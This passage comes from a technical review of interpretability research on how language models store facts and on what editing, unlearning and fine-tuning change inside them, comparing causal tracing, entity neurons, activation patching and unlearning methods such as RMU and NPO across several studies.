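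A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a low threshold. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, three search methods all classified 77% of facts as inconsistent, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but even the remaining facts in LLaMA3-8B had little overlap, averaging 16–19%, compared with 3% for the inconsistent ones.

Low overlap could just mean that the search is noisy. To check, Chen and colleagues deleted and replaced facts by editing the neurons they had found. For a deletion they set the neurons' weights to zero, and for a replacement they subtracted the old answer's vector and added the new one's. Unlike the trials in BERT, this compares the two operations on the same neurons. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, the results were as follows, where one is the best possible score:

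| Neurons edited | Operation | Original phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one phrasing | Deletion | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for one phrasing | Replacement | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 8% |
| Those for all phrasings | Deletion | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those for all phrasings | Replacement | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 93% |

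Deletion and replacement fail in similar ways. Editing the neurons for one phrasing of a fact barely affects other phrasings, and editing the neurons for all phrasings damages the rest of the model. For most facts, then, neither operation has a small, stable set of neurons to act on. The comparison doesn't show that these neurons are the best place for either operation, because the researchers chose them by searching for the old answer.

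Attention partly determines which of these neurons become active. When Chen and colleagues weakened a prompt's highest attention scores, its knowledge neurons became less active and the right answer became less likely. Strengthening the same scores changed the answer's probability much less. They attribute this to saturation, since attention in an unmodified model already activates the right neurons. If so, deletion and strengthening can both act on attention, but deletion can have a larger effect there.

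### All three operations in one model

Hase and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three operations. They asked whether locating a fact helps predict where an edit will work. To locate facts, they used causal tracing, the method used to choose which layer ROME edits. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones carry an effect.

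One of the prompts is "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again, and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally they repeat the noisy run but overwrite the activations at one place with those saved from the clean run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

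effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the largest effect across token positions. An effect of one means that restoring the activations was enough to bring back the answer, and zero means that it made no difference. Many of the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly had their strongest effects outside layers 4–9, which ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some peaked in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20.

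The researchers then edited each fact at several of the model's 28 layers. They measured success as the change in the target answer's probability, divided by the largest change possible. They tested replacement and strengthening on all 652 facts, and deletion on the 489 whose answers had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to remove.

They did this with ROME, with MEMIT, which spreads a similar update over five layers, and with ordinary fine-tuning of either one or five layers, which limited how far any weight could move. For each combination of method and operation, they calculated R², the share of the variation in success that a set of predictors explains. The first number in each cell below uses only the edited layer as a predictor, and the second adds the tracing effect:

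| Method | Deletion | Strengthening | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.947 → 0.948 |
| MEMIT | 0.925 → 0.925 | 0.905 → 0.906 | 0.677 → 0.678 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.643 → 0.646 | 0.383 → 0.393 | 0.756 → 0.758 |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 0.698 → 0.700 | 0.424 → 0.436 | 0.775 → 0.777 |

For ROME, tracing adds at most 0.001 to any of the three values, and across the whole table it adds at most about 0.01. Knowing where tracing locates a fact therefore hardly helps in choosing where to change it, whether the aim is to delete, strengthen or replace it. For replacements with ROME at layer 6, its default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

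This is most surprising for deletion. One would expect a deletion to work best where the model holds the information, whereas a replacement might work at a layer unrelated to the old fact, because it can write a new answer strong enough to override the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that, because every layer adds to the residual stream, a large enough change at one layer can cancel or outweigh what other layers contribute. On this view, many layers could hold a given fact, and training happened to use some of them. The researchers left this hypothesis for others to test. One difficulty with it is that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a model's layers usually damages it.

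They also checked whether the facts were too spread out for location to matter. The tracing effect predicted editing success no better in the 74 cases where it was concentrated in a few layers. Tracing helped slightly more, adding at most 0.032, when they trained the model to give the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, the same input that causal tracing uses. Since deletion and strengthening gave similar results, they concluded that the weak link between tracing and editing does not depend on whether the objective lowers or raises a probability.

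The table doesn't show that the three operations change the same weights, because the researchers chose the layer for every edit. It also doesn't show that the operations work best at the same layer. R² measures how much success depends on the layer, so two operations could have the same R² but work best at opposite ends of the network. For replacement with ROME, average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of its R² of 0.947 probably reflects failure at that one layer.

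The operations also differed on paraphrased prompts. With ROME, the edited layer explained 53.7% of the variation in success for deletion, but only 24.0% for strengthening and 27.9% for replacement. Apparently, the choice of layer affects how well an edit carries over to new wording more for deletion than for the other two operations. MEMIT gave a similar pattern, but with fine-tuning the layer explained little of the variation for any of the three. All these results come from short English prompts and one model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers did not run deletion or strengthening on their second model, GPT-2 XL.

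A direct test would be to train a model on each objective with all its weights trainable, then compare which weights changed. Researchers who patch activations between original and unlearned models come closer to this, but only for deletion.

Tracing may still help to choose a region that works well on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two ordinary language models with two diffusion models of matching size, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, causal tracing and a direct search for the best place to edit led to the same region, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose a layer for editing that fact. The editing experiments in the diffusion study changed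 500 facts in a single batch, so they show where edits work best overall. The study also covers only replacement.

### Neurons for whole entities

Instead of looking for the neurons behind one fact, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for a neuron that responds to a person, place or work whatever the prompt asks about it. They call such neurons entity cells. They took 200 popular entities and used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each neuron's activation z was from its usual level, in standard deviations, and ranked the neurons by

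(mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

which favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of entities. Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons in the top layers of BERT, but they looked at the position where the model predicts the answer. The two searches probably pick up different steps of recall, one in which the model identifies the subject and one in which it produces the answer.

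The researchers suppressed a cell by multiplying its activation by a negative number. Using a factor of −3 on the cell for Barack Obama reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 cells passed a test that required suppression to substantially reduce recall about the matching entity without causing a general breakdown.

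They then tried the reverse, switching on an entity's cell when its name was missing from the question. They replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the placeholder the average activations of many entities. They tested 109 questions that the model got right with the real name, meaning that the first token of a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens. Switching on the matching cell restored a correct answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell and 1.8% for the average alone. The 63.3% may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity.

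In this model, one neuron can often block or restore access to the facts the model stores about an entity. Restoring access doesn't insert new knowledge. The model already stored the name of Obama's spouse, and the neuron only made it available when the question didn't include the name "Obama". Turning the neuron up or down can't make the model output someone else's name.

To change that answer, Yona and colleagues had to optimise a new vector and add it at the last token of Obama's name, in the cell's layer. They chose the vector to make a different name more likely on four prompts about Obama's spouse while preserving six other facts about Obama. This single case suggests that insertion can act at the same site as the other operations and still differ from them, because it has to supply a new contribution, while deletion and strengthening can adjust an existing one.

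Entity cells are also too coarse for most single-fact deletions. Suppressing Obama's cell affects many facts about him, and some entities share a cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share one, so suppressing it could damage recall about both.

The results were weaker in other model families. The researchers applied the same two tests to each and switched on up to five cells per entity in the second:

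| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Entities recovered by activation, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, suppression worked for 40 entities, but activation recovered only 5 of them. A neuron can be necessary for recall without being sufficient to produce it. Many of the best places to weaken a fact may therefore be of little use for restoring or strengthening it.

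### Where a new answer falls behind the old one

Most methods for locating facts look for the parts of a network that produce the answer the model already gives. This suits deletion and strengthening, which target that answer, but a replacement has to promote a different one. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues therefore compared the ranks of the old and new answers inside an unedited LLaMA-7B. They applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after every layer and averaged each answer's rank over 10,000 prompts.

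In the low layers, the old answer rises in rank at the subject's last token, while the new one barely moves. In the middle layers, both rise sharply at the position where the model predicts the next word. Shi and colleagues attribute this to attention, which seems to bring in any answer that fits the relation, much as the relation heads do. In the early part of the high layers, the old answer gains probability and the new one loses it. A replacement therefore has to close the gap between the two answers in the low and high layers, but it can leave the middle layers unchanged, even though they matter for recalling the old answer.

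They tested this by making 10,000 replacements at once in LLaMA-7B and counting how often the new answer became more likely than the old one:

| Layers edited | Original prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Low only | 98.4% | 80.6% |
| High only | 89.8% | 56.6% |
| Both | 99.8% | 85.4% |

Editing both regions works best, but editing only the low layers works almost as well. The high layers therefore help with a replacement but are not strictly necessary. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that a change in one place can make up for what happens elsewhere.

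Shi and colleagues did not test deletion or strengthening, but their account suggests that deletion and replacement could differ in whether they change attention in the middle layers. This attention already promotes both the old and new answers, so changing it would do little to help a replacement. A deletion could work by disrupting it, but might also harm other facts with the same relation.

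## What changes inside a model when a fact is deleted

To tell whether a deletion has removed a fact from storage or only blocked access to it, researchers patch activations between the original model and the version trained to forget the fact.

### How patching separates storage from access

The experimenter gives the original model and the unlearned model the same prompt, and copies some of the original's activations or weights into the same place in the unlearned model. The rest of the computation runs as usual. If the old answer returns, the deletion changed the part that was replaced or something that feeds into it.

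Suppose a single key-value pair produces the answer, with a coefficient of 1 and a value that adds 2 to the score of "Paris". A deletion can remove this contribution by changing the coefficient, the value or both:

| What the deletion set to zero | Contribution afterwards | With the value restored | With the coefficient restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
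| Value | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Both | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

If restoring only the coefficient brings the answer back, the unlearned model must still hold a usable value. Restoring only the value is less informative, because if the answer doesn't come back, the value may have been intact already, or the deletion may have changed both parts.

Hong and colleagues ran these tests on LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each model they chose ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, and trained the model to forget them using 6,000 passages per concept from pretraining data. One method was gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with an extra term that keeps the model's other outputs close to the original. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses and is the basis for NPO.

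They then restored one component at a time, in windows of five neighbouring layers, and compared the scores the model gave to possible next tokens with those of the original model:

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores, averaged over the next 30 tokens for ten questions about each concept. A recovery of one means the original output is fully restored.

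| Restored component | Recovery |
|---|---|
| MLP values, any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring attention also changes what later MLP layers receive, so it can restore their coefficients indirectly. With everything else held in its unlearned state, restoring attention recovered only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the coefficients in the last three layers still recovered 0.8 or more.

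Unlearning had hardly changed the model's values, but it had changed the coefficients that set how strongly each value contributes to the output. Multiplying the unlearned model's values by the original model's coefficients therefore produces almost the original output. Hong and colleagues suspect that training can change behaviour faster by adjusting the coefficients of deep layers than by rewriting the values.

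This is strong evidence that the deletion acted late in the network, but weaker evidence about where the model stores the fact. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) proposes that signs of knowledge in the last two layers come from producing output rather than from stored knowledge. Any model that can write "Hogwarts" needs values that promote the word, whatever the question was. The intact values in the last layers may serve this general purpose, and the link from Harry Potter to Hogwarts may be stored in earlier layers.

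### How deep a deletion goes

A newer test, in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), patches in the opposite direction. It copies the unlearned model's residual stream into the original model, which retains the fact and can still decode it. If the original model then fails to give the answer, the copied activations no longer contain it.

They worked with TOFU's fictitious authors and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They also trained a model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. At each layer l, they copied this model's stream into the original and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer, D_never(l). They then did the same with the unlearned model to get D_unlearned(l). The share of the fact erased at that layer is

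e(l) = D_unlearned(l) / D_never(l), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The depth score averages e(l) over the layers where D_never(l) exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger D_never(l). A score of zero means the fact is intact, and a score of one means the activations carry no more of it than those of a model that never learned it.

For example, one model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, activations from the never-trained model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, but those from this unlearned model lowered it by only 0.299. The deletion therefore removed 23% of the fact at that layer, and 21% over all layers.

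The logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step directly to the same intermediate activations, gave a very different result of 80% erased. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to training that shifts the activations, so the fixed scoring step can no longer extract the answer but the original model's later layers still can.

They compared eight methods, using for each the settings that did best on forgetting, privacy and general ability:

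| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |
| GradDiff | Make the old answer less likely while training on retained data | 0.515 |
| NPO | The same, with a push that fades | 0.619 |
| RMU | Move internal activations towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the old answer | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | As NPO, but without comparing to the original model | 0.739 |
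| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative to the old answer | 0.816 |
| UNDIAL | Imitate the original's output with the old answer's score lowered | 0.871 |

A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained on the facts from models that were not, and only AltPO and UNDIAL exceed it. Teaching a model to refuse produces the shallowest deletion, while teaching it another plausible answer produces a deeper one. But a deep deletion can still leave traces in the output. UNDIAL scored only 0.091 out of 1 on tests of whether its outputs resemble those of a model that never saw the deleted authors.

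Depth also depends on the training settings and the type of question. A higher learning rate raised NPO's score by 0.199, enough to cross the threshold. In one model trained to say "I don't know", the average depth was 0.624 for yes/no questions but below 0.05 for every other type, including names and book titles. The researchers' explanation is that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name.

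These results qualify the findings of Hong and colleagues. Gradient difference, which both studies tested in similar forms, removed about half of the fact from the residual stream, so its effect isn't limited to the last few layers. However, the original model had learned the TOFU facts in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas Harry Potter appears throughout the pretraining data. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. The depth scores may therefore overstate how deeply unlearning erases pretrained facts, such as the capital of France.

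A high depth score doesn't prove that the weights have lost the fact either. If a deletion reduced a coefficient in an early layer to near zero, the answer might never enter the residual stream, and the score would be close to one even though the value vector was intact. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats activation patching as complementary evidence and copies weights between models to identify which parameters cause a behaviour.

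### Overwriting the representation

Gradient methods define their goal by the output and leave training to find the internal change. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) specifies the internal change instead. It picks a layer and a random vector u, and minimises

‖h(x) − cu‖² + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²

Here h(x) is the residual stream at that layer for a text x that the model should forget, and c sets the size of the random target. The second term keeps the stream for other text x′ close to its original value, h₀(x′), and α sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

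This objective replaces what the model computes about the unwanted text with noise, rather than making a specific answer less likely. The later layers then receive that noise as input. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that this makes next-token scores more random, so the model answers incorrectly or produces nonsense.

RMU can destroy the representation at the layer it targets and still leave the knowledge in the weights. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that Arditi and Chughtai recovered much of the knowledge from an RMU model by removing a single direction from its activations. They suggested that the model detects a harmful prompt and adds a large vector that drowns out the rest of the residual stream. If so, RMU mainly blocks access to the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting*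 (2026) also describes this as the purpose of earlier methods of this kind.

Another method, MLP Breaking, trains each MLP's output on the unwanted text to be orthogonal to its original output. This acts closer to where facts are thought to be stored, but success is still defined by activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly changes activations along the directions in which they vary most and leaves the directions in which they vary little as they were, which helps explain why further training can undo it.

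Destroying a representation also differs from never having formed it, but the depth score can't show this difference because its maximum is one. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities of unlearned models were from those of a model retrained without the deleted data. The divergence was about 5–7 for gradient ascent and NPO, and about 2–4 for methods that move the model back towards its earlier state, including subtracting a task vector. Gradient ascent and NPO made the deleted text much less likely than it was in the retrained model.

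*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes only the part of the residual stream that points towards the answer, instead of replacing the whole stream with noise. For each prompt, it uses the logit lens to find the layer from which the answer remains the model's top word. It then minimises the squared cosine between the stream at that layer and the answer's output vector, which is the direction that raises the answer's score.

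One test question was the name of a geology author born in Karachi. The original answer was Hina Ameen, but a model that had never seen this author answered Anaya Jehangir, as did the TULIP model. The RMU model still answered Hina Ameen, and the NPO model gave the same name without the space. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, TULIP scored 0.89 on the statistical comparison with a model that never saw them, against 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU. But storing TULIP's weights at 4-bit precision lowered its score to 0.30. The researchers suspect that a change confined to a single direction is too localized to survive coarse rounding.

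### Removing neurons and features

Some methods delete a neuron's value directly by setting its column of the second MLP matrix to zero, so restoring the coefficients can't bring back what the neuron contributed. But a neuron is usually involved in many facts, so deleting its value can affect the others too.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to separate these overlapping contributions. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a much larger set. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to choose which weights to delete. It switches on one feature at a time, uses the autoencoder to translate it back into a pattern over neurons, and sets to zero the weights of the neurons where the pattern is strong.

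Researchers taught Gemma 2 models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then deleted them using either a feature-based or a neuron-based method. The feature-based method stopped the models from giving the right answer in about 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the neuron-based method. The gap was much larger on rephrased questions, at about 70% against 25%. The feature-based method also did less damage to unrelated facts. These figures measure only the models' outputs, so they don't show whether other values inside the models still hold traces of the deleted facts.

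*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* forces a feature linked to the unwanted topic to a large negative value whenever that feature becomes active. Like RMU, this adds a large vector to the stream, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A feature-based deletion therefore affects storage only if the developer uses the feature to change weights rather than activations.

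Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, combine the two. They find a direction d, of length one, that distinguishes prompts about a person from noise, and remove it from the activations h:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

They then train a small set of added weights to reproduce these refusals without the filter. They describe several of the resulting models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as cases of "true erasure". They base this label on how often the model mentions the person and how much probability it gives the name early in its answer. Both are properties of the output, and thoroughly blocking access to the knowledge could produce the same results.

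Locate-and-edit methods also change the second MLP matrix. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) delete everything a model knows about an entity such as Jackie Chan by changing the outputs for many prompts to "Unknown". Separate edits for his birthplace and his films can change the weights in conflicting ways, so Han and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the edited activations close together. This deletion changes stored values by writing a new response into them.

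### Whether the patch brings the answer with it

A possible flaw in patching is that the activations may carry the answer from the donor model, which contains it, into a model that has lost it.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers trained to recognise categories such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to the deleted category, then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original. This raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100% for a method that trains on random labels. It also raised accuracy from 0% to more than 95% in a model retrained from the pretrained version without any of the bird pictures used in fine-tuning.

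Jang and colleagues conclude that the retrained model had kept features for birds from its pretraining on a much larger image collection. That is plausible, but the intervention moved each feature by ten times the difference between the two models, far past its original value, so the patch itself may have supplied the bird information. One method, which resets layers of the network, allowed no recovery. Jang and colleagues regard this as real deletion, although the reset layers may have become unable to use the restored features.

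Kim and colleagues demonstrate the transfer directly in a language model that had never trained on certain TOFU authors. They replaced its residual stream at one layer and one position with that of a model that had trained on them. Its accuracy in predicting the next token of the answers rose from 0.61 to 1.00. The donor had already formed the answer by that layer, and the recipient's later layers only had to turn it into a word. Recovering a fact with a late patch therefore doesn't prove that the recipient still stores it.

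This weakens the most striking result from Hong and colleagues, because they got it by restoring coefficients in the last few layers. They copied only the coefficients, so the words had to come from the recipient model's own values, but a model that never learned the facts might have suitable values too. The natural control is to patch the same coefficients into such a model and measure how much less it recovers. For Harry Potter, that would require pretraining a model without any text about the books.

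Mixing two models can also cause effects that neither shows alone. In *Represented but misread* (2026), patching activations from one training stage of a model into another sometimes changed the result by more than the difference between the two stages' own results.

The depth score avoids part of the problem by using the unlearned model as the donor and the original model as the recipient. The original could still rebuild the answer from its own weights, but comparison with the never-trained donor largely corrects for this. The correction works less well in early layers, where the original can rebuild so much that patching makes little difference, so the score leaves those layers out. The method therefore reveals little about storage in the early MLP layers.

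Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used a patch that can't contain the deleted answers. They trained one model to answer "I don't know" about some TOFU authors. They then made a second model forget different authors and measured how its activations changed on questions about those authors. The average change at each layer gave a direction. Subtracting it from the first model's activations restored over half of the lost performance on English questions in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect.

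The direction came from facts about other people, so the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned model itself. Both models had learned to say "I don't know", so the direction may partly represent a general tendency to refuse. But Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train a model to refuse. They also found that unlearning changed the activations mostly in the later layers, which is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results.

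The strength of the intervention was chosen using the deleted questions, so the recovery figures are upper limits on what this technique can achieve. In Qwen, close to half of the lost performance did not return. Training may have removed those facts, or a single direction may be too crude to undo every change in how the model retrieves them.

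## What changes inside a model when a known fact is strengthened

Researchers have studied strengthening less than deletion or insertion. Hase and colleagues defined a separate objective for strengthening, and Dai and colleagues strengthened facts by doubling the activation of a few neurons, but neither group strengthened facts through training and then examined what had changed inside the model. Most of the remaining evidence comes from training studies with other aims, such as reducing false answers or improving scores on trivia questions.

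### Four ways to strengthen a fact

In the earlier example, a single key-value pair adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the score of "Paris". Training could enlarge the coefficient by changing the key, or by changing attention so that more information about France reaches the MLP layer. It could also write a second copy of the fact into another pair, or make the key respond to wording that did not activate it before.

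| What training changes | Score, usual wording | Score, new wording | Score, usual wording, if someone then deletes the original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Larger coefficient | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Better routing by attention | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Extra copy | 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Response to new wording | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 |

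Three of these changes have the same effect on the model's output for the usual prompt, so that output can't be used to distinguish them. Only the extra copy adds to what the model stores, and only it preserves the answer after the original value is gone, while the other changes improve access to what is already stored.

Some direct evidence supports routing. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that multiplying two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values by five substantially increased factual recall, as did enlarging three of the 270,848 values in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. But the attention heads involved take most of their information from an attribute word in the prompt, so part of the gain may come from weakening a competing answer.

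Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, separated routing from content more carefully. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and found a direction in the residual stream that depends on which country the question names. They removed the parts of this direction that encode the continent itself, then reversed what remained. This changed both the answer and the continent information that later layers formed. A Llama model showed no sustained effect of this kind in a related test, so routing may differ between models. Applying the method to a model before and after a fact is strengthened could show whether strengthening improves routing.

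### Training on facts the model already knows

In the best-known study of this kind, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. They then sorted the facts into four groups: those for which the model's top answer was always right, those for which it was sometimes right, those for which only other sampled answers were ever right, and those the model never got right, which they counted as unknown.

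The model fitted known facts much faster than unknown ones. When accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5–10 passes through the data, it had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. As it went on to fit the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could otherwise have answered. A simple linear formula captured most of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86):

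accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Fitting an unknown fact therefore hurt slightly more than fitting a known one helped.

They also trained separate models on each kind of fact:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on "sometimes right" test facts, at the best stopping point |
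|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% |
| Right only in samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% |

None of the test facts appeared in training, so practising some half-known facts made other half-known facts easier to recall. Learning the answer format can't explain the differences, because all the training sets had the same format. Most likely, training improved the model's access to facts it already stored, although the researchers tested only one model and didn't look inside it.

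A derivation in *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) suggests how training on one fact could help with another. How strongly the relation's token attends to a subject depends on q·k, the product of a query vector for the relation and a key vector for the subject. A training step on one fact increases q·k for its subject. The same matrices produce q and k for every subject, so the step also increases q·k for subjects with similar keys. In the same derivation, similar subjects also move towards the trained answer. Training on "Paris" for France could therefore make a model more likely to look up Italy's capital, but also more likely to answer "Paris" when asked for it.

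Changing attention alone can be enough to make stored facts retrievable. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies a small transformer with one attention head and an MLP layer that already stores the facts. Fine-tuning leaves the MLP layer fixed and trains the attention head to identify from examples which relation a prompt is about. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, and the theory predicts that the number needed grows very slowly with the number of stored facts.

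The reverse experiment trains only the attention layers of a full-sized model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), models trained this way learned only about 1% of the unknown facts and kept more of what they already knew. Training only the MLP layers caused the usual forgetting. This fits a division in which attention handles access to stored facts and MLP layers take in new ones. The paper gives a more cautious explanation, that models forget less when they learn little new material, whichever weights are frozen.

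### How repetition changes a knowledge circuit

A knowledge circuit is a small part of a network that can recall a set of facts largely by itself. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked these circuits during continual pretraining, in which an already trained model is trained further to predict the next word in new text. They used short biographies of 50,000 people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 27 times. There were four entirely invented people for every real celebrity with invented attributes. The models were GPT-2 Small and Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, all with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

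At intervals, the researchers scored every connection between components by its effect on the answer and kept enough of the top-scoring ones to reach at least 70% of the whole model's performance. In GPT-2 Small, they kept 8,000 of 32,491 connections. They measured how concentrated this circuit of connections was by its entropy, H = −Σ P log P, where P is one connection's share of the total importance. Low entropy means a few connections account for most of the importance.

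Entropy fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. Ou and colleagues call these two phases formation and optimisation. GPT-2 Small switched phases at the seventh pass through the data, and TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 at the first. During formation, heads that fetch information from the subject appeared in the middle and deep layers, while heads that respond to the relation became rarer. During optimisation, the set of connections stayed fairly stable but performance kept rising. The researchers infer that the lower layers were by then building richer descriptions of each person.

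The model had none of these facts at the start, so formation is part of insertion. The optimisation phase is closer to strengthening, since the model keeps training on facts it has begun to learn. To test how much the circuit's structure mattered, the researchers imposed the circuit from one stage on models from other stages. During formation, the choice of circuit made no difference. By the end of training, the circuit from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than the one from before it. Strengthening thus seems to need a suitable circuit first, and then to improve the information passing through it.

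The comparison of rare and frequent facts supports this. The models recalled frequent facts better, but a circuit found using facts that appeared only once did about as well on frequent facts as the frequent facts' own circuit. The frequent facts' circuit did poorly on rare facts. The better recall therefore did not come from a better circuit. Repetition had apparently improved how the models represent each person, which is closer to a change in storage than in access.

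The models also learned facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people. The celebrities' attributes were invented too, so this isn't strengthening in the strict sense. But it suggests that a model can attach a new fact to a familiar name more easily than it can learn both the name and the fact.

In a further experiment, Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies. More than 60% of the connections in the old circuits changed. Mixing in some of the original texts, known as replay, reduced the forgetting and brought parts of the old circuits back into use. Ou and colleagues conclude that a model can keep the potential to recall a fact it seems to have forgotten. But replay also teaches the old facts again, and the experiment doesn't separate reactivation from relearning.

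### Bringing hidden facts to the surface

If frontier models already store most of the facts they get wrong, strengthening those facts could correct many errors without adding new ones to the model's knowledge. Calderon and colleagues, whose test separates encoded facts from known ones, also looked at which encoded facts are hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from obscure ones, but it could directly recall only 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. Reversed questions were also harder, though not when the model could choose from a list of answers. Natural rewording made no significant difference in any of 13 models. For these models, learning to answer reworded questions would probably help little, while learning to answer reversed ones could help a good deal.

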